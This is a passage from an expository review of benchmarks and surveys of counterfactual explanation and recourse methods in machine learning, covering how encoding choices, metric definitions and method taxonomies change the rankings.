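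The repeated samples look slightly easier for the two methods that always succeed. The other two methods solved more cases, and their average distance rose by about 70%, presumably because the extra cases were harder.

Comparing two methods only on people for whom both find a counterfactual removes the bias, and Karimi and colleagues did this for MACE. In the invented example, this would correctly rank method A first, with a distance of 1.1 against 1.5 for method B, but it would ignore the five applicants who are far from approval. Counting each failure as a fixed distance includes them, but the ranking can then depend on the distance chosen. In the example, method B still looks better for any value below 4.

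### How the storage of categories changes the result

The way a program stores categories also affects distances, so it can change which counterfactual is nearest for the same applicant and model. In the loan example, a change of employment counts as 1, so the nearest counterfactual is an employee with an income of 35, at a distance of 1.5. Many programs use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column. Employment then has one column for "employee" and another for "self-employed", and a change of employment changes both by 1. The same counterfactual is then at 2.5, which is farther than staying self-employed with an income of 50, at 2.0.

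The Adult dataset has 20 input columns in CARLA and 51 in Recourse Bench. For CARLA, Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced every categorical feature to two values, the most common one and everything else (such as "husband" and "non-husband"), because several methods can't handle more. A counterfactual that switches to "non-husband" doesn't specify which of the other categories the person should be in. The simplification also hides the original penalty method's difficulty with features that have many categories.

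Recourse Bench keeps the full categories, but its version of the penalty method doesn't seem to try them in turn. Switching a category on Adult moves at least one column by a full unit, which makes the L2 distance at least 1. Successful cases had an average distance of 0.08, so almost none of them can have switched a category, even though exactly four columns changed on average. If the model would approve a person only after a change of occupation, the search would count as a failure, though the 2017 method would have tried other occupations.

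Three methods designed to anticipate later changes to the model, ROAR, PROBE and ClaPROAR, have the opposite problem. On the linear Adult model they changed all 51 columns, with average distances between 0.16 and 0.27. Those distances are too small for most people to have really changed category, so the columns must hold fractions, like the race of 0.3 in the first law-school experiment. The 51 columns presumably include sex and age, which were meant to stay fixed. Unless the count includes rounding differences, these counterfactuals describe people who could not exist. Recourse Bench gives all three methods a validity of 100%.

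### Same names, different programs and measures

Each benchmark result describes one implementation with one set of settings. DiCE needed about 0.1 seconds per person on COMPAS in CARLA and about 5 seconds in Recourse Bench. Feature tweaking often failed on COMPAS in the comparison with exact methods but succeeded for everyone in Recourse Bench. In CARLA, the optimal action from the integer program of Ustun and colleagues often left the decision unchanged. Pawelczyk and colleagues had the program produce 150 actions per person and searched those for one that worked, but it still succeeded for nobody on the linear COMPAS model. The program enforces the desired decision as a constraint, so these failures probably come from the setup.

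The definitions of the measures also vary between benchmarks. Both benchmarks report "yNN", a measure of how well the recorded data support a counterfactual. CARLA bases it on how many of the five nearest records get the same decision as the counterfactual, so higher is better. Recourse Bench uses the average distance to the five nearest records, so lower is better.

CEL's plausibility measure depends on a normalizing flow, a type of density model. PPCEF, one of the methods tested, also uses a normalizing flow in its search, and it did well on plausibility. Furman and Zięba helped develop both CEL and PPCEF. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a different density measure would be a fairer test.

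Ahmed and colleagues checked their own programs more thoroughly than the others did, by rerunning experiments from the original papers. For Growing Spheres, only one of four results came within 15% of the published figure, and it measured the classifier's accuracy rather than the search. The results for how many features change were far from the published ones. Ahmed and colleagues had no original code or data for the penalty method, so they didn't rerun the law-school or diabetes examples. They confirmed on a small artificial problem that the method crosses the decision boundary, and that scaling by the MAD discourages changes to a feature where change is heavily penalized. For seven of the 27 methods, they could use neither the original code nor the original data.

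They also conclude from the four COMPAS samples that their results vary little. The standard deviations are mostly small, but some of the averages are far from those in the main table. CFVAE, which uses a generative model, succeeded for 38% of people on the neural network in the main test and for 77% across the four samples, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The corresponding figures for DiCE's L2 distance on the linear model were 0.35 and 1.25. The random choice of 50 people is unlikely to explain differences this large, and the paper doesn't discuss them.

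Some of the paper's conclusions also don't match its tables well. It says the penalty method consistently runs in under a second, but three of the method's four neural-network tests took between 8 and 40 seconds in total. It uses COMPAS to argue that changing few features often reduces plausibility, but on that dataset the penalty method changed one feature and stayed much closer to recorded cases than ROAR, which changed all seven.

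Rankings can reverse from one dataset to another. LARR, another method designed to anticipate changes to the model, found no valid counterfactual for anyone on the COMPAS neural network. In a separate test of seven such methods on German credit data, all of LARR's counterfactuals stayed valid when a second network, trained on a related dataset, replaced the first. The other six methods had between 34% and 76% of their counterfactuals stay valid.

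A lender would do better to test two or three methods on its own model and a sample of the applications it has refused than to pick the top-ranked method in any of these tables. It should count how often each method fails and check whether some of the counterfactuals describe people who could exist.

### How the surveys sort the methods

Surveys cover more methods than benchmarks do, because a survey doesn't require running each method's code. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, searched three databases for papers on explanation that mention causes or counterfactuals. They used a program to sort the thousands of results into four groups based on words that tend to occur together, then kept two groups and picked 240 papers from them by hand. They didn't follow up the references in those papers and acknowledge that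 they may have missed relevant work. The paper gives the number of algorithms as 26 in one place and 18 in another, and its summary table lists 25.

The benchmarks and surveys classify algorithms by different criteria, so they group the same few methods quite differently. Chou and colleagues sort algorithms by their underlying theory, CARLA by whether they treat features as independent of one another, and Brughmans and colleagues and Recourse Bench by type of search. The six families in Recourse Bench extend those of a 2022 survey by Karimi, Barthe and colleagues.

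| Method | CARLA | Chou and colleagues | Brughmans and colleagues | Recourse Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penalty method | independent features | instance-centric | – | gradient-based |
| DiCE | independent features | instance-centric | gradient descent | gradient-based |
| Growing Spheres | independent features | instance-centric | neighbour-based | heuristic search |
| FACE | dependent features | instance-centric | – | search among records |
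| SEDC | – | regression-centric | neighbour-based | – |
| MACE | independent features | constraint-centric | satisfiability solver | – |

The "instance-centric" class isn't much help to someone choosing a method, because it groups methods with different requirements. The penalty method needs gradients, Growing Spheres needs only the model's decisions, and FACE needs past records. Chou and colleagues say the whole class relies on random changes to features, but gradient descent doesn't change features at random. They also group SEDC with methods that use the weights of a regression model, although SEDC needs only the model's score.

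Properties are just as hard to compare across surveys. Chou and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it leaves features such as gender unchanged, a property others call actionability. In CEL, a plausible counterfactual lies where real cases are common. Chou and colleagues also mark MOC as lacking diversity in their summary table but praise it in their text for returning a diverse set.

The benchmarks and surveys also disagree about what "model-agnostic" means. CARLA classifies four of its 11 entries as model-agnostic (Growing Spheres, AR-LIME and two versions of FACE) and the penalty method as gradient-based. Chou and colleagues use "model-agnostic" more or less as a synonym for "post-hoc", meaning that the method explains an already trained model. The penalty method qualifies under that usage, even though their own table lists gradient descent as its optimiser. Brughmans and colleagues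 define a model-agnostic method as one that uses the model only to turn inputs into outputs, but they apply the label to MACE, which needs the model's code.

### Is an explanation the same thing as a recommendation?

The benchmarks mostly treat counterfactual explanation and recourse as the same thing. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that researchers call counterfactual explanation "recourse" when people are involved, and Ahmed and colleagues describe recourse as generating counterfactual explanations that tell people how to change an outcome. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues separate the two in the subtitle of their 2022 survey, *Contrastive Explanations and Consequential Recommendations*. Chou and colleagues also distinguish finding the nearest counterfactual from finding a set of actions that suits the person.

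Merging them affects the scores. CARLA lowers a method's score each time the method changes sex or race. That is sensible for advice, but it also penalises explanations that would reveal discrimination. Chou and colleagues say that a counterfactual should never change gender because this would show a bias in the explanation, but the bias would be in the lender's model.

Benchmarks that score methods as sources of advice also don't test whether the advice works. Pawelczyk and colleagues left out causal methods because these usually require knowledge of the true causes, which nobody has in practice. Ahmed and colleagues plan to add them, and say that a full assessment would often need studies with people. For now, a method can rank first on either benchmark even if the changes it recommends would fail once they affected other features, such as when a new job changes someone's income.

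Chou and colleagues consider the lack of causal theory the field's main failing. They found only one algorithm that uses a causal model, and conclude that the rest produce explanations based on "spurious correlations". This criticism is fair when counterfactuals are used as recommendations, but much less convincing when they are used as explanations, which only have to be true of the model. They also cite experiments in which causal information helped people who knew nothing about a task but didn't improve the decisions of people who already knew something about it.

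### Claims that later work has overtaken

Most of FACE's counterfactuals broke the age rule in the census experiment by Markou and colleagues, and FACE made about 1.4 forbidden changes per person on the Adult dataset in CARLA. These results are evidence against Chou and colleagues' argument that any counterfactual feasible in FACE's sense is automatically plausible and so leaves fixed features alone.

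They also interpret Article 22 of the GDPR as giving a right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice of the European Union later found that right in Article 15.

Ahmed and colleagues warn that solver-based methods often become exponentially slower on large datasets or deep models. This is still a practical problem for large neural networks, but OCEAN and its successors have largely overcome it for forests of shallow trees. The forest results in Recourse Bench come from feature tweaking, a heuristic that took about 11 minutes per person on Adult. Those forests had no depth limit, which made them harder to search. None of the benchmark's 27 methods is an exact program for forests, so it doesn't show how an exact method would have performed on them.
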